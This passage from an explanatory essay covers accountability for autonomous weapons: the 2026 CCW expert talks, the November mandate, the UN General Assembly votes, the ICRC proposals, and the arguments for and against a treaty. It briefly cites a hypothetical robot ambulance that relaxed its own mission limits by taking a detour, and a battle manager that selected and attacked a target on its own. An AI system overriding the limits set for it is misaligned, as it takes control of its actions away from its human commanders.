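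The responsibility measures came from a draft that delegations had debated earlier that week. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate supported the draft's principles that accountability cannot pass to machines, and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain subject to the rules on responsibility. Ukraine's delegate quoted a sentence on the means and methods of warfare that began "States must ensure individual accountability". Other paragraphs covered suppressing and investigating violations. On 3 September the chair reduced the paragraph on countries' internal mechanisms to what he considered essential, to avoid interfering in domestic matters. According to another United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed the fact that this version kept a responsible human chain of command and control.

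The draft combined two views by making the state responsible for ensuring that individuals are accountable. If "accountability" meant guilt, a government could not always ensure this, because in the modified bridge case there is nobody to convict. The term is more workable if it means that a named person must explain the decision, which a government can always require.

The final text is more lenient toward makers than toward commanders. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer refers to design and development, and that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the draft. The text also no longer mentions ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch said that the risk measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's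 use and expected effects.

Britain's delegate, like Filler, had distinguished tracing a system's output from finding the accountable person. Losing the word "traceable" therefore makes it harder to explain a decision, more than it makes it harder to identify who is accountable. Investigators at the bridge would know who the commander was, but might never learn why the system estimated the risk at 4%.

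The elements create no new legal duties. France reminded the group that the text was not a treaty. Türkiye said for the record on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that even paragraphs containing "must" only reflect obligations a state already has. But Ukraine had argued that a paragraph on reviewing new weapons could help develop a legal standard whatever form the text took. Türkiye's long list of reservations suggests that it, too, expected others to cite the text later.

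### The November conference and the vote in New York

The convention's members met from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. By September, 76 states had supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them voting members. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 members, but the convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

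Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose a milder verb. The experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

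Campaigners called the mandate watered down, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement. It is a small advance because it is for an instrument itself, whereas the previous mandate was only for elements of one. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that prevented negotiations can also prevent a binding result.

Russia told the September meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its own methods. It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that in 2023 a Russian diplomat said of human control that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Russia's language has since moved closer to that of other states, but outsiders cannot check whether a state is meeting a commitment it defines for itself.

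The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much more specific rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The proposal would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude objects whose use can change, such as a bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

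These rules would make it easier to decide who answers for an attack. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, launching the drones near Bakhmut would have broken the ban on targeting people. Programming a drone to attack propane tanks at a petrol station would have broken the limit on objects. In both cases an inquiry could look at what people chose before the launch, without interpreting how the machine selected its target.

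Supporters of a treaty have far more votes in New York, where the UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. The resolution cannot compel anyone to negotiate, and an "instrument" need not be binding, but the resolution shows that the obstacle in Geneva is the consensus rule rather than a general lack of support.

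Bruun and colleagues note that states could move the talks to the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies and influence others, but probably not those with the most advanced systems.

### A treaty or the law as it stands

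States for and against a new treaty on autonomous weapons agree that the law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons, and that it places duties on states and people, not machines. Opponents of a treaty argue that humans are therefore already accountable. In March 2026, according to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch described the opposite argument, that the law needs new rules to close gaps in accountability.

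The best argument for a treaty is that it could create duties that someone can breach before anybody dies. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four measures from the draft that the experts debated in September:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the use is lawful
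- limits on targets, time, area, scale and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission limits
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

If a treaty made these measures compulsory, a state that used a weapon it could not deactivate would be in breach even if the weapon never hit a civilian. Officers would also have specific duties, which would make an outcome like the one after the Kabul strike less likely. The third measure would rule out a weapon that relaxes its own limits for the sake of the mission, as the robot ambulance did with its detour.

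Defenders of existing law reasonably reply that fixed rules suit some weapons and not others. A limit on the number of attacks may make sense for a drone over a town but could leave a ship defenceless against a large salvo. A list of limits can also become a substitute for judgement. An officer who has set an area, a time and a maximum number of attacks may think the work is done, although the law still requires them to ask whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

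The Lieber Institute article, which explains the American position sympathetically, questions whether flexible standards hold up in a long war. Its example is Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify people as targets. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the software had a reported error rate of 10%. At that pace, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, about 100 of them misidentified. Israel's rules differed from American ones, but the example shows that requiring "appropriate" judgement may guarantee little when nobody specifies a minimum.

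There is therefore a stronger case for a treaty with rules that an inspector could test, such as a requirement for a working means of deactivation, than for one with another general phrase about human judgement. States have spent years on such a phrase and still interpret it differently.

### Machines that advise and machines that give orders

The September elements concern weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty based on them would not have covered Lavender, because a human formally approved each target. On the last day, in den Bosch recorded that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. Like Directive 3000.09, the description may exclude a weapon that attacks a particular formation soldiers have picked out, but it includes one that chooses its own targets from a category. It therefore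 covers Wood's anti-tank weapon, but not the Maven software behind the Minab target list.

Other international texts cover more than weapons, but none assigns responsibility for a machine's orders. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI in general, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia voted against. On the same day the Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them.

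The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, also considered military AI as a whole. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), covers risks, opportunities and governance, so its scope includes decision-support and battle-management software. The title places responsibility at the design stage, a stage the experts in Geneva dropped from their text a year later. The report is guidance and does not bind governments. By February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI, according to CIGI.

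The description in the September elements would probably cover the battle manager at the bridge in version B, because it chose and attacked a target. Under the Red Cross's proposals, the strike would be unlawful if the system was aiming at enemy soldiers, but possibly lawful if it was aiming at a tank. The machine attacked nothing in the crossing, so unless the experts widen the description in the next two years, each army will still decide for itself whether software may send its soldiers across open ground.
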